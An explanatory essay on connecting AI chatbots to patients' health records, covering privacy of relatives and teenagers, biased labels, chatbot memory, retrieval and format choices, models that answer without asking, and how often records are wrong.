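A user who adds family history to ChatGPT may disclose a mother's breast cancer and a brother's bipolar disorder without either relative's consent. Doctors have always recorded such details without asking the relatives, but they have a duty of confidentiality that a chatbot company doesn't. The advice rarely depends on who the relative is. For example, "a close relative had bowel cancer before 50" is enough to raise the question of earlier screening.

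Many people also ask on behalf of someone else, as the donated ChatGPT conversations showed. A daughter caring for a father with dementia has good reason to upload his medicine list, but his psychiatric notes from the 1980s would seldom help her. Since he can no longer decide, she has to consider what he would have wanted. The assistant also has to keep his details separate from hers. One participant in Taheri and colleagues' study, who did research for clients, found that the assistant had begun to treat a client's details as the participant's own.

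Adolescents' records are a harder case, because a parent with access may be the person they want to keep something from. A 15-year-old might not ask a doctor for contraception if a parent could read about it. *Adolescent and parental proxy online record access* (Hagström, Hägglund and Blease, 2025) describes how countries handle this. National systems in Sweden, Norway and the UK generally end parents' access when the child is between 11 and 13, and give young people their own access at 16. Between those ages, either the parent or the child can apply for access. Finland sets no minimum age, and parents' access depends on a clinician's assessment and the child's consent.

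A chatbot can undo the limits health services place on parents' access to a child's record. A parent who uploaded the record when the child was 10 may still have the copy when the child is 15, after the health service has closed the parent's account. Where parents keep access for longer, a parent who asks "Why is my daughter always tired?" could be told about a prescription she obtained in confidence. OpenAI limits Health in ChatGPT to adults, so the daughter can't connect the record herself and see what the answers reveal. Products that accept a teenager's record could withhold reproductive, psychiatric and drug-use entries from the parent by default, with an exception for immediate danger.

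### Labels that change the advice

Records contain judgements as well as facts. In *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, Bärkås, Kharko and colleagues (2023) surveyed 12,334 users of Sweden's national patient portal who had recently received care. Among those who had received mental health care, 38% had felt offended by something in their record, compared with 18% of other respondents. The survey was optional and appeared when people opened their records, so those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Still, it suggests that many patients would object to a chatbot repeating judgements about them from their notes.

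The wording of a record may also influence advice. If a doctor has written "non-compliant" about a patient who couldn't afford the tablets, a model could treat it as a character trait and recommend a simpler, less effective treatment. Direct evidence that labels alter recommendations comes from demographic labels. *Same child, different risk* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of 1.7 million outputs from nine models, in which patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ were more often sent to urgent care or offered invasive procedures without a clinical reason.

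Wang and colleagues asked seven chatbots which of two healthy ten-year-olds was more likely to become obese, with "all other conditions" equal. The chatbots chose the child from the low-income household in 40 of 42 comparisons. Most also rated Black and Hispanic children as at higher risk than white children on the majority of topics. These answers have some basis, since obesity is more common in those groups in the United States, and the question prompted the chatbots to pick a child. But Western chatbots tended to choose the rural child and Chinese ones the urban child, perhaps because they had learned averages from different countries.

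An average is a poor basis for advice about a child whose weight, diet and sleep are in the record. Some traits matter medically, such as sex when a drug can harm a pregnancy, so removing them all would make advice worse. The case for leaving out race is stronger, except when a question calls for it. The short profile in Google's experiment listed race for every patient.

Models can also add stigma that the user didn't express. A participant in Taheri and colleagues' study described themselves as an author "with" multiple sclerosis, and a writing assistant suggested "despite having" instead.

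### What chat logs reveal

A chatbot can build up a health profile without being connected to a patient's record. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 7,051 memories that ChatGPT had saved about 766 people, taken from the donated conversations described earlier. A language model classed 41% of them as containing health information, under a broad definition that included a person's age or job if it gave context to a health question. In more than 95% of cases, the user's preceding message had not asked ChatGPT to remember anything. The researchers searched for phrases such as "remember this", so they would have missed unusually worded requests. OpenAI has since changed how memory works.

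Some memories described a temporary symptom as a lasting trait. In one, lightly disguised for publication, the user "experiences a persistent dry cough" and an evening fever. The person may have recovered within a week. If a later chat uses that memory, the model could treat a new cough as part of a chronic illness and give the wrong advice about how urgently the user needs care.

Deleting what people say about themselves doesn't remove every clue to who they are. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) took the histories of 1,057 users, removed messages that stated personal traits such as age, gender or religion, and had the Llama 3.3 model guess the users' traits from the rest. It named the right country for about four in five users. Its gender guesses were less accurate than the headline results suggest, since it was right for about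 76% of users and guessing "man" every time would have been right for 66%.

The study did not include attempts to infer illnesses, so it can't show how easily someone could recover a diagnosis. Some conditions are probably easy to infer. For example, questions about sushi, back pain and car seats suggest a pregnancy that the user has never mentioned.

Wrong guesses are also risky. Llama identified only half of the women and none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. Its explanations linked technical topics with men and modern interests with the young. A health assistant that made the same mistakes might overlook pregnancy in a software engineer, or underestimate the chance of a heart attack in a 60-year-old who asks about 3D modelling. Asking users their age and sex would be safer than inferring them.

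### Secondary use

Companies can also use health data for purposes other than answering the patient, such as research, model training and advertising. Nissenbaum's test is whether these uses serve the aims of health care. Research into a disease plainly does. Training a model to recognise a heart attack sooner arguably does too, although the company also profits. Using a cholesterol result to sell supplements does not, because it takes advantage of a worry the patient disclosed to get help.

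People seem to draw similar distinctions. Five of the 12 participants in Taheri and colleagues' study found secondary use more acceptable if it served a collective purpose and wasn't tied to their identity. One participant, who had never told an assistant about their disability, would share more to "contribute to science". It also matters who receives the data. In a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, which Taheri and colleagues cite, 60% of respondents would rather have AI than a person read their private paperwork, provided that the software kept no copies and passed none on. If the pictures went to a technology company, only 17% of disabled respondents would still choose the AI.

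Removing names partly meets the condition about identity, but unusual details can still identify a person. A company that wants to use health conversations for research therefore has reason to restrict who can search them, as well as to remove identifiers.

Patients can be harmed by suspecting that their data has been misused, even when it hasn't. One participant wondered whether the company behind an assistant had looked at their chats about disability before turning them down for an internship. There is no evidence that it had, but a patient with the same worry might stop mentioning symptoms, and would then get worse advice.

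### People with thin records

Personalised advice works better for people who have seen doctors regularly. A recent immigrant, or someone whose clinic is outside the networks that supply records to chatbots, may have an almost empty record. At best they get the general answer, but the model may instead treat a missing kidney diagnosis as a sign of healthy kidneys when nobody has tested them. Patients who withhold their psychiatric history for good reasons face a milder version of the same problem. A model can reduce the gap by prompting patients for important illnesses and medicines whenever the record is sparse.

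Xie, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, expect the inequality to extend to medical appointments. Most people who have paid chatbots and wearable devices are already well placed to look after their health. If they arrive with detailed AI summaries, clinicians may give them more time than other patients. Nobody has yet measured this effect, but clinics could watch for it.

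### Remedies

Four of the eight people who discussed a switch on every message with Taheri and colleagues turned it down. One explained that they could not say in advance when a fact would be relevant. For example, someone who mentions an ulcer while asking about heartburn doesn't foresee that it will matter when they ask about a fasting plan six months later.

Running the model on the user's own phone would keep the record away from the company, and one cautious participant saw this as the strongest form of control. It would limit the record's use in training and advertising, and its exposure if the company's servers were breached. But a partner who knows the phone's passcode could still read the record, and the smaller models that fit on a phone may give worse medical advice.

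Memories that expire would suit temporary facts, such as a cough or a course of antibiotics. Another participant proposed a limit of a year, but applying that to everything would be dangerous, because a penicillin allergy matters just as much after a year. Software could set the limit by type of fact and ask the user before deleting anything that affects safety.

It also helps if the assistant explains why it mentioned a fact. One participant wanted to be told which earlier remark had prompted the mention, which would let users spot a mistake. But the explanation repeats the fact, so it is a poor idea on a shared screen or in text meant for someone else.

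The most direct remedy is to let the model recall a fact only when the task requires it. *HEAMS* (2026), an evaluation of memory systems, tested such a rule on 729 tasks, each with some facts that the answer could include and others that it should omit. With everything in the context, the model disclosed 51% of the off-limits facts. One memory system disclosed 35%, and adding the rule cut this to 17%. However, the answers also included fewer of the permitted facts, down from 63% to 57%. Greater privacy may justify leaving a detail out of a letter to a landlord, but the detail missing from a fasting plan could be the patient's ulcer.

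## Choosing which parts of the record the model sees

A product that uses only the facts a question requires has to work out which facts those are. Clinicians usually think about what would change their advice, then check the chart for it. Software can follow the same order:

1. List the facts that could change the answer.
2. Fetch those facts from the record.
3. Ask the patient about anything missing or doubtful.
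4. Leave the rest of the record out of the context.

Software that starts from the record instead is more likely to repeat the mistake in the skin-redness answer, which covered only the diagnoses already on file.

### A question about a cold remedy

Suppose a 67-year-old man has linked his record to a chatbot and asks whether he can take a cold remedy. The remedy contains paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States), pseudoephedrine to unblock the nose and dextromethorphan to suppress a cough. Most adults can take all three, but several facts about him could make the remedy unsafe.

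| Fact that could change the answer | Why it matters | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure or heart disease | Pseudoephedrine can raise blood pressure and strain the heart | Conditions, latest readings |
| Severe kidney disease | The kidneys clear pseudoephedrine from the body | Conditions, latest kidney test |
| Enlarged prostate or narrow-angle glaucoma | Pseudoephedrine can block urination or raise pressure in the eye | Conditions |
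| Antidepressants | Some interact dangerously with dextromethorphan, pseudoephedrine or both | Medicine list |
| Liver disease or other paracetamol products | Too much paracetamol damages the liver | Conditions, the patient |
| An earlier bad reaction | It may happen again | Allergies, a search of the notes |

The software fetches the man's conditions, medicines and allergies, plus his latest blood pressure and kidney results. He takes tablets for high blood pressure, but his last reading, eight months ago, was 158 over 94. The record can't show what he bought at the pharmacy this week, so the chatbot asks what else he is taking for the cold and whether he has a newer blood pressure reading. He has no newer reading, and he is already taking paracetamol every six hours.

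The model can now advise against the remedy, because pseudoephedrine could raise his blood pressure further and he would be doubling up on paracetamol. It can suggest a saline spray and asking the pharmacist about the cough. The context leaves out his knee scans and the notes from counselling after his divorce. It does include his medicine list, even if that shows an antidepressant he would rather not mention, because the model can't rule out a dangerous combination without it.

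*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates the first and third steps. The software sits between the user and the chatbot. It uses a map of medical facts to list the plausible answers to a question and find facts the user hasn't mentioned that would distinguish between them. It then asks the user a few questions and passes the replies to the chatbot.

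One test had 487 questions about whether a food was safe for someone with an undisclosed health condition. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly approved 42 of the 186 unsafe foods when it answered directly, and 6 with the software's help. GPT-5.5's wrong approvals fell from 22 to 14. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 5 to 26, although it also rejected fewer safe foods. The models couldn't ask questions when answering directly, so the test can't show whether the software chooses better questions than a chatbot would by itself.

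### A short profile, full notes or a search

Companies charge for a model's input by the token, which is a word or part of a word. In Google's experiment, clinicians found a short profile about as helpful as full notes, and Sayres and colleagues report that the profile averaged 742 tokens and the notes 23,178. Hospital patients can have far longer records. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) used the notes of 68 Stanford patients, half of whom had 400 notes or more. They tested nine models on 508 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting one of these patients.

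| Method | Typical input | Approximate input cost per question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed short profile | 742 tokens (Google) | Less than a cent | Lacks test results and anything found only in notes |
| Full notes, or as many as fit | 23,178 tokens (Google); over 350,000 (Stanford) | $1.90 at Stanford | Important facts get lost, and the oldest notes may not fit |
| Search on demand | 50,000 tokens (Stanford) | $0.27 at Stanford | The search may miss something |

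The Stanford costs follow from the researchers' estimate that searching would save $837, or 86%, across all the questions at Claude Opus 4.7's prices.

The most successful kind of search compared meanings. Software split the notes into passages, converted each passage and the question into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and gave the model the 50 passages closest to the question. This worked at least as well as filling the input with recent notes, while using 69% fewer tokens on average. Searching for shared words gave less consistent results. Letting the model run its own series of keyword searches was no better than a single search by meaning, and for Claude Opus 4.7 it was worse than supplying the recent notes.

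The best result came from Claude Opus 4.7 when it was given recent notes. Its answers included 78% of the facts in reference answers that clinicians had checked. Some of the other 22% may be a matter of judgement, since scores rose by an average of 12 percentage points when the researchers accepted other valid readings of a question. The score also gives trivial and vital facts equal weight. Invented facts were rare, and 99.2% of the facts in a sample of answers matched the record.

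Models don't always use all the text they are given. When given recent notes, Claude Opus 4.7 missed a 2019 breathing test that showed severe airflow obstruction, although the test was in its input. It found the test after a search removed most of the other notes. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) reports that six models' accuracy ranged from 37.6% to 59.5% depending on where in the record the answer was, though with wide margins of error. Irrelevant history seems to distract the strongest models only slightly. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), unrelated reports lowered GPT-5's accuracy at reading medical images from 86% to 84%.

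A search can also return passages that resemble the question but don't matter. *MedBeads* (2026), a proposal for reorganising records, distinguishes this kind of relevance from clinical completeness. A search for "cold remedy" might return notes about the man's previous colds and miss his glaucoma. The list of facts should therefore come first, so that the software can search for "glaucoma", "prostate" and "pseudoephedrine" by name. Searching also didn't make it easier to combine facts from several visits. With a search by meaning, scores on Stanford questions that required this were 13 percentage points lower than on questions that a single source could answer. With recent notes, the gap was 12 points.

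Clinicians at Duke University's hospitals use an assistant called Scout, which searches one patient's record and cites a source for each claim. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, report a median cost of $1.51 per task when clinicians searched the patient's entire history and $0.13 when they searched the last 30 days. Clinicians may have chosen the longer search for harder tasks, so the length of the search period may not explain the whole difference. Between May and July 2026, Duke replaced the all-time option with a two-year window. That saves money, but it would hide a drug reaction from five years ago. Cost is also becoming a weaker reason for such a limit, since the median across all tasks had fallen to $0.09 by September.

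Citations like Scout's help a clinician catch invented facts but not omissions, and they can also be wrong. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on hospital discharge summaries and found them worse at identifying the supporting passage than at answering the question.

### How a model requests data

At Keio University Hospital in Tokyo, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *EHR-MCP*, connected GPT-4.1 to hospital records through the Model Context Protocol, the method that Claude uses to reach HealthEx. The tasks came from the team that oversees antibiotic treatment. One was to estimate how well a patient's kidneys were clearing waste around the day treatment began:

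1. The software sends the model the question and a list of five tools, with the details each one needs.
2. The model requests the patient's basic information, which includes weight.
3. The software looks this up in a copy of the hospital's data, refreshed every 24 hours, and returns it.
4. The model requests blood tests between two dates of its choosing and picks out the creatinine result, a measure of kidney function.
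5. It sends that result to a calculator tool with the patient's age, sex and weight, then reports the answer.

The researchers ran six tasks ten times each on the records of eight patients. GPT-4.1 always chose the right tools and did most tasks almost perfectly. Many of its mistakes happened at the fourth step. It sometimes chose a range of dates so wide that the results exceeded the tool's limit, or requested only the day in question and missed the latest test. It also misread long results. On the hardest task, counting the days of antibiotic treatment after a patient's blood cultures became negative, it gave the wrong answer for some patients all ten times.

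When antibiotic data were unavailable, GPT-4.1 reported two drugs copied from an example in its instructions. It is an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer of these errors. Better tools would also prevent some of them. For example, the model wouldn't have to guess a date range if a tool returned the latest blood pressure reading, and it would be less likely to mistake missing data for an answer if the tool returned "no data available".

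When Claude uses a patient's record through HealthEx and the relevant parts aren't clear, it can ask the user whether to look further back (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features*).

### How the format affects accuracy

FHIR data is written for software, with many labels and codes around each fact, so a product often converts it before giving it to a model. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (Pator, April 2026) tested whether the format matters. Five open models, which anyone can download and run, had to list the current medicines of 200 synthetic patients. They received the medicine data in one of four formats: the original FHIR code, a table, plain sentences with current medicines first, or a timeline from oldest to newest. The scores below penalise both missed and invented medicines, and 100 is perfect.

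| Model | FHIR code | Table | Sentences | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64 | 68 | 70 | 64 |
| Mistral-7B | 72 | 88 | 91 | 86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 93 | 95 | 92 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 99 | 99 | 87 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mistral-7B scored 19 points higher with sentences than with FHIR code. But the sentences were already sorted into current and past medicines, which was most of the task, so the sorting may have helped more than the prose. Llama-3.3-70B, by far the largest model, did well with every format except the timeline. BioMistral-7B, which had extra training on medical papers, never produced a usable list.

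The models left out medicines more often than they invented them. With FHIR code, Mistral-7B omitted hydrochlorothiazide, a common blood pressure tablet, for 34 of the 53 patients taking it. In the cold-remedy example, an omission like that could hide the reason to avoid pseudoephedrine. The small models also missed many medicines when patients had more than about 7 to 10 current ones. Mistral-7B found 96% of the medicines for patients who took only one, but 24% for those who took 11. Llama-3.3-70B remained almost perfect up to 16 medicines, the most any patient took.

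All five models are well behind current ones, so a leading chatbot is unlikely to lose track of a tidy list of ten medicines. The small-model results matter more for products that run on a phone to protect privacy. Newer models can still overlook information in the record, as the Stanford test showed. *RxEval* (2026), a test of drug recommendations, gives examples in which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored a documented allergy or a current medicine, but it doesn't report how often this happened. Neither test compared formats, so it is unclear how much format affects the latest models. Sorting medicines into current and past is still worth doing because it takes very little effort, although a stopped medicine that the record still marks as active will be put in the wrong group.

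### Models that answer without asking

A model can ask for a missing fact only if it recognises that something is missing. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested this with questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. When questions lacked important context but had no obvious signs of danger, five models gave an inappropriately definite answer between 73% (GPT-5.4) and 96% (DeepSeek R1) of the time. A question about a cold remedy belongs in this group. When the question sounded urgent, the rates were only 5% to 36%. Instructing the models to seek clarification and express uncertainty reduced the overall rate by only four to eight percentage points.

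Models can also stop consulting a record too early. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, July 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. In each of three rounds, the model could request results one at a time before giving a diagnosis and treatment. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68%. On average, the models obtained 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when the genetic results needed to choose a treatment became available. Some made only one or two requests before answering.

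Models that gathered more information were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69. This doesn't prove that extra requests would have improved the weaker models, because stronger models may be better at both gathering and interpreting data. An AI rater applied a scale designed for doctors' reasoning to the models that showed their full reasoning, and 91% of the assessments met the standard for high quality. A clinician could therefore find a model's explanation convincing even if the model never looked at the decisive test.

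More context can also lead a model to assume too much. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested models on questions from patients following a prescribed procedure. Extra information about the procedure cleared up some points, but the models then made unsupported assumptions about how the patient was getting on. Even when told not to do this, every model made an error in more than a third of its answers on average.

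### Training models to ask

Most medical exam questions include all the facts needed to answer them, so a model trained on them gets little practice at noticing when facts are missing. In *Enhancing the Medical Context-Awareness Ability of LLMs via Multifaceted Self-Refinement Learning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated 100,000 health questions, many with details deliberately left out. A model answered each question, criticised its own answer (for example, for not asking about current medicines) and rewrote it. The researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. HealthBench scores rose by about 18 points for two models and 26 for a third. The models had also learned from a stronger model's answers, so self-criticism doesn't explain the whole improvement.

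Other methods reward good questions more directly. In *PCQC* (2026), a simulated patient answers even the questions the model considered but didn't ask, so training can reward each possible question for what it would have revealed. *ResidencyRL* (2026) trains a model through whole simulated consultations. In one, a patient demanded exploratory surgery for a self-diagnosed fistula, an abnormal passage between organs. The untrained model accepted the diagnosis, but the trained one kept asking questions until the patient admitted there was no fistula. Real patients may get tired of so many questions, whereas simulated patients answer every one.

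A model can often give some help while it waits for a reply. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes instructions that tell a model to ask focused questions about facts that could change the answer, while giving useful guidance and stating its assumptions. If someone asks for a cold remedy, the model might suggest a saline spray straight away and ask about blood pressure before discussing pseudoephedrine. All four models tested with these instructions scored higher on a harder version of HealthBench.

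### Data minimisation and completeness

The GDPR requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) measured how much personal detail a model needs to answer well. The researchers took messages that people had sent to chatbots, removed as many personal details as possible, and restored them step by step until the answer was as good as the one to the original message. GPT-5 needed 5.7% of the details intact. Another 8.6% could be made vaguer, such as "a city in the U.S." for New York, and the rest could be removed. When models had to predict which details they would need, they tended to keep too much.

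Those messages covered many subjects, and a name or a city rarely affects an answer the way a kidney result can, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could do without 94% of a patient record. But making details vaguer would work for some medical facts too. For the question about the cold remedy, "severe kidney disease: no" is as useful as ten years of blood tests.

A short profile reveals less than full notes and may work just as well on average, but it can still fail a patient whose most important fact is in an old note. Suppose the man had a racing heart after taking a decongestant nine years ago, and the doctor described it in a note but never added it to the allergy list. Neither a short profile nor the last two years of records would include it. A search of all his notes for "decongestant" and "pseudoephedrine" could find it and pass a single sentence to the model. This limits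 what can leak into an answer or a chat history, but the company running the search still has to handle the whole record.

Some questions justify showing the model more from the start.

| Question | Reasonable starting point | Reason to widen access |
|---|---|---|
| How long does a cold last? | No record | The user describes severe or unusual symptoms |
| Is this shop-bought remedy safe for me? | Conditions, medicines, allergies and a few results | A search finds an earlier reaction |
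| What does this test result mean? | Earlier results of the same test, conditions and medicines | The result has changed without an obvious cause |
| Why does this symptom keep coming back? | Several years of relevant notes | Earlier investigations were inconclusive |
| Should I ask to restart a medicine I once stopped? | Every note about that medicine | The reason for stopping is unclear |
| Can you summarise my history for a new specialist? | Most of the record, minus anything the patient excludes | The specialist needs something the patient left out |

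The last three need more of the record because the answer depends on how an illness developed or what doctors have already tried, and a list of current conditions shows neither. Wider access is also easier to justify when a mistake could cause serious harm, or when the short profile is nearly empty.

When a patient's chatbot asks to look further into the record, it can include the purpose, as in "May I search your older notes for reactions to decongestants?" The patient can judge that request more easily than a general request for access to their record, and agreeing to it doesn't give the model access to the counselling notes.

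## Finding out-of-date, missing and wrong entries

Software can retrieve the right part of a patient's record and still mislead the patient, because that part may be wrong. The man with the cold might have stopped his blood pressure tablets in the spring, or started an antidepressant that another clinic prescribed, and his medicine list would show no sign of either change. In Google's experiment, the model sometimes misread dates in the record. An out-of-date entry is harder to catch than a misreading, because a model can read it correctly and still give the wrong advice.

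### How often records are wrong

The best evidence is about medicines, because researchers can ask patients what they take and compare the answers with the recorded list. *Discrepancies in prescribed medications* (Bosch-Lenders, Stoffers and colleagues, 2026) covered 751 Dutch patients aged 60 and over, who took eight prescribed medicines on average. It compared the family doctor's list, the pharmacy's list, and a third list that a nurse made during a home visit without using the doctor's. The lists differed on at least one medicine for 72% of patients, and on 22% of all medicines.

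The researchers collected this data between 2010 and 2012, and records may have improved since. But they found broadly similar results in Swedish and Norwegian studies, and concluded that lists differ for 70% to 80% of patients and 20% to 40% of medicines. When they differ, the doctor's list may still be right, since the patient may have misremembered or the pharmacy may have made the mistake. About a third of the differences were in the dose, and another third involved medicines that only the patient mentioned.

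Fully accurate medicine lists are rare. In *Evaluation of a Web-Based Medication Reconciliation Application Within a Primary Care Setting* (Gionfriddo, Hu and colleagues, 2022), pharmacists interviewed 224 patients at six US clinics, just after an appointment at which staff normally review the medicine list. Only 17 patients, under 8%, had a fully accurate list. On average, about 40% of a patient's medicines needed a correction, most often because the patient no longer took them. These patients took 11 or 12 medicines each, compared with about seven for the clinics' patients overall, so a typical list is probably more accurate.

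Notes contain mistakes too. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (2020), Bell, Delbanco and colleagues surveyed 22,889 US patients who had read notes from their own appointments. Of these, 21% said they had found a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious. The most common kind of very serious mistake was a wrong diagnosis. One patient was about to have an operation, and their notes omitted an allergy that had previously caused anaphylaxis, a life-threatening reaction. Another had been advised to end a pregnancy because a note listed the gestational sac as 25 millimetres instead of the 2.5 millimetres in the ultrasound report. Software with access to both documents might catch a contradiction like that.

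Nobody checked the patients' reports, and only 22% of the people invited to take the survey responded. Patients can also overlook mistakes. Among respondents who had read four or more notes in the past year, 27% reported finding a mistake.

Healthwatch's *The extent and impact of inaccurate NHS patient records* (2025) reports a similar figure for England, where 23% of 1,800 adults had noticed errors or gaps in their records. Of those, 29% said a diagnosis was missing from their record and 9% said it listed a condition they didn't have. Some gaps may exist only in the NHS App, which usually shows a summary going back no further than November 2023, but an AI model that reads only the summary would still lack the missing information.

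### What an error rate means for a whole list

Suppose a patient's list has ten medicines and each entry has an 80% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one entry makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that the whole list is right is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%

On average, two of the ten entries will be wrong.

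Independence is only a rough assumption. In the Dutch study, 78% of medicines had no disagreement and patients took about eight each, so the same calculation predicts full agreement for about 14% of patients (0.78⁸), but the actual figure was 28%. In the US trial, with 12 medicines and 60% of them correct, the prediction is 0.2% and the actual figure was nearly 8%. The difference arises partly because some patients have short lists, which are more likely to be perfect. Errors also cluster, since one hospital stay can make several entries wrong at once, while someone who sees a single doctor and rarely changes treatment may have no errors.

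Entries for some medicines are more likely to be out of date than others. In *Discrepancies in patients' medication lists from pharmacies in Sweden*, Hammar, Mzil and Eiermann (2022) checked 2,567 prescriptions with patients. Among anti-inflammatory and antirheumatic medicines, which include ibuprofen, 31% of prescriptions were no longer current, compared with under 1% for medicines that prevent blood clots, such as warfarin. An old ibuprofen prescription is therefore weak evidence that someone still takes ibuprofen, and much less reliable than a warfarin prescription.

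Most questions depend on only a few entries, which makes record errors easier to manage. If an answer depends on two entries in a ten-entry record, and each is 80% likely to be right, both will be right about 64% of the time. Confirming those two with the patient improves the answer more than correcting the other eight.

### How errors get in and stay in

When a doctor stops a medicine, others who keep a list of the patient's medicines may not find out. *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions* describes the process at UW Health, a Wisconsin health system, before October 2017. The prescriber updated the clinic's record but didn't have to tell the pharmacy. Prescribers who chose to could phone, fax or message the pharmacy, or ask a colleague to do so. If the message arrived, pharmacy staff still had to find the right prescription and cancel it. *CancelRx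 Case Study* cites research from 2003 in which pharmacies later dispensed 5% of the medicines that doctors had stopped.

CancelRx, the system that UW Health then introduced, sends the pharmacy an electronic cancellation unless the prescriber opts out. It can pass on only what the prescriber has recorded, so if a patient stops taking a tablet because it makes them dizzy and tells nobody, both lists remain wrong.

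Hammar and colleagues found a similar problem at Swedish pharmacies in interviews in 2020 and 2021. A national database kept each prescription until it expired, usually after a year, and doctors could not legally view the database. Of the prescriptions on patients' printed lists, 10% were no longer current, 9% were duplicates and 3% had the wrong dose. About a third of patients took at least one prescription medicine that was missing from the list. Sweden has since replaced the database with a shared national list that doctors may view.

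Over-the-counter medicines are often missing from the record. The Swedish pharmacy lists exclude them by design, although 55% of the patients used them. According to *Implementing a New Electronic Health Record System in a University Hospital*, Finland's national prescription service also omits them and contains many prescriptions that patients aren't using. Staff may miss over-the-counter medicines even when they take a medicine history in person. *Medication Reconciliation as Part of Admission Management* reports that many patients in a hospital urology department mentioned these medicines and supplements only when interviewers specifically asked and gave examples.

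Prompting patients to fill in missing entries seems to help. *Using personal health records for medication continuity during transition of care* compares two earlier studies. A Dutch national record that relied on pharmacy data captured 67% of patients' medicines, while a system that prompted patients to update their own records captured 82%. The systems also differed in other ways, so prompting may not explain the whole gap.

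When a patient's care is split between providers, a medicine missing from one provider's record can look like one the patient doesn't need. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) includes a woman with type 1 diabetes whose family doctor's record listed no insulin, because a hospital supplied it. Anyone with type 1 diabetes needs insulin to survive, so a careful reader would notice the gap. A missing blood thinner would be much harder to spot, since most people don't take one.

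Patients also adjust medicines they take only when needed. In the Dutch study, the lists differed on 38% of these, compared with 16% of medicines with a fixed dose and schedule. For medicines applied to the skin, the figure was 64%. Bosch-Lenders and colleagues suggest that patients gradually change how they use such medicines without telling the doctor or pharmacist.

### When the notes and the list disagree

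A doctor may write in a note that a patient has stopped a medicine but leave it on the structured list. Software could look for such differences, but many are harmless. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (Jiang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared 27,552 mentions of medicines in clinic notes at Vanderbilt University Medical Center with the structured history. Only 17% had an entry with exactly the same standard name at the same visit. The figure rose to 90% when the researchers also accepted the same ingredient or a medicine of the same broad type, within 30 days before or after the visit.

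Strict matching would therefore give clinicians many false alarms about brand names and dates. Loose matching can miss a real change, such as a switch from one blood thinner to another, because it may count the two drugs as a match. The exact percentages are uncertain, since a language model identified most of the mentions and an audit classed only 58% of a random sample as valid.

Copying old information into a new note makes it look recent. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) analysed 104 million clinical notes for *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* and found that half the words were repeated from earlier notes. Much of that repetition is useful, since a colleague reading only today's note still needs to know about a heart attack ten years ago. But staff can also copy symptoms and examination findings that have since changed, as *Detecting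 clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* points out.

A doctor might write "possible asthma" after a patient has wheezed for one winter. The next doctor shortens it to "asthma", and four others copy that. A model searching the notes would find six mentions of asthma, five of them without the word "possible", though only one doctor had considered the diagnosis. Software can reduce this problem by tracing repeated text to its first appearance and counting it once.

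Patients who spot a mistake may struggle to get it corrected. In the English survey, 20% of those who had noticed errors or gaps found it hard to convince staff about part of their medical history because it wasn't in the record. One of Bell and colleagues' respondents had been sober for six years, but their record still listed social drinking, and new doctors believed it.

### How models respond to false statements

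A good clinician might notice that a recorded diagnosis doesn't fit the patient's symptoms and test results. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) tested whether a single false sentence could lead AI models to abandon their own judgement. They gave three models 8,627 multiple-choice medical questions and added a sentence after the answer options. One version of the sentence gave invented evidence for a wrong answer, such as a guideline change that never happened. Another only called the wrong answer correct, as in "The correct answer is D."

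The bare assertion was more persuasive than the invented evidence. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three models, chose the false answer 49% of the time after the assertion and 21% of the time after the invented evidence. R1-14B, a much smaller model, did so 73% and 63% of the time. The invented evidence may have been less persuasive because a model can compare it with its medical knowledge.

Many entries in a patient record are assertions without supporting detail. A problem list might contain the word "epilepsy" and a code, with no description of the seizures or record of who made the diagnosis. The experiment suggests that a model could accept such an entry too readily, but the comparison is loose because a sentence naming the correct option in an exam question resembles an answer key, while an old diagnosis rarely settles a patient's question so directly. Linzmayer and Elhadad also note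 that their added sentences were cleaner than the errors in real records.

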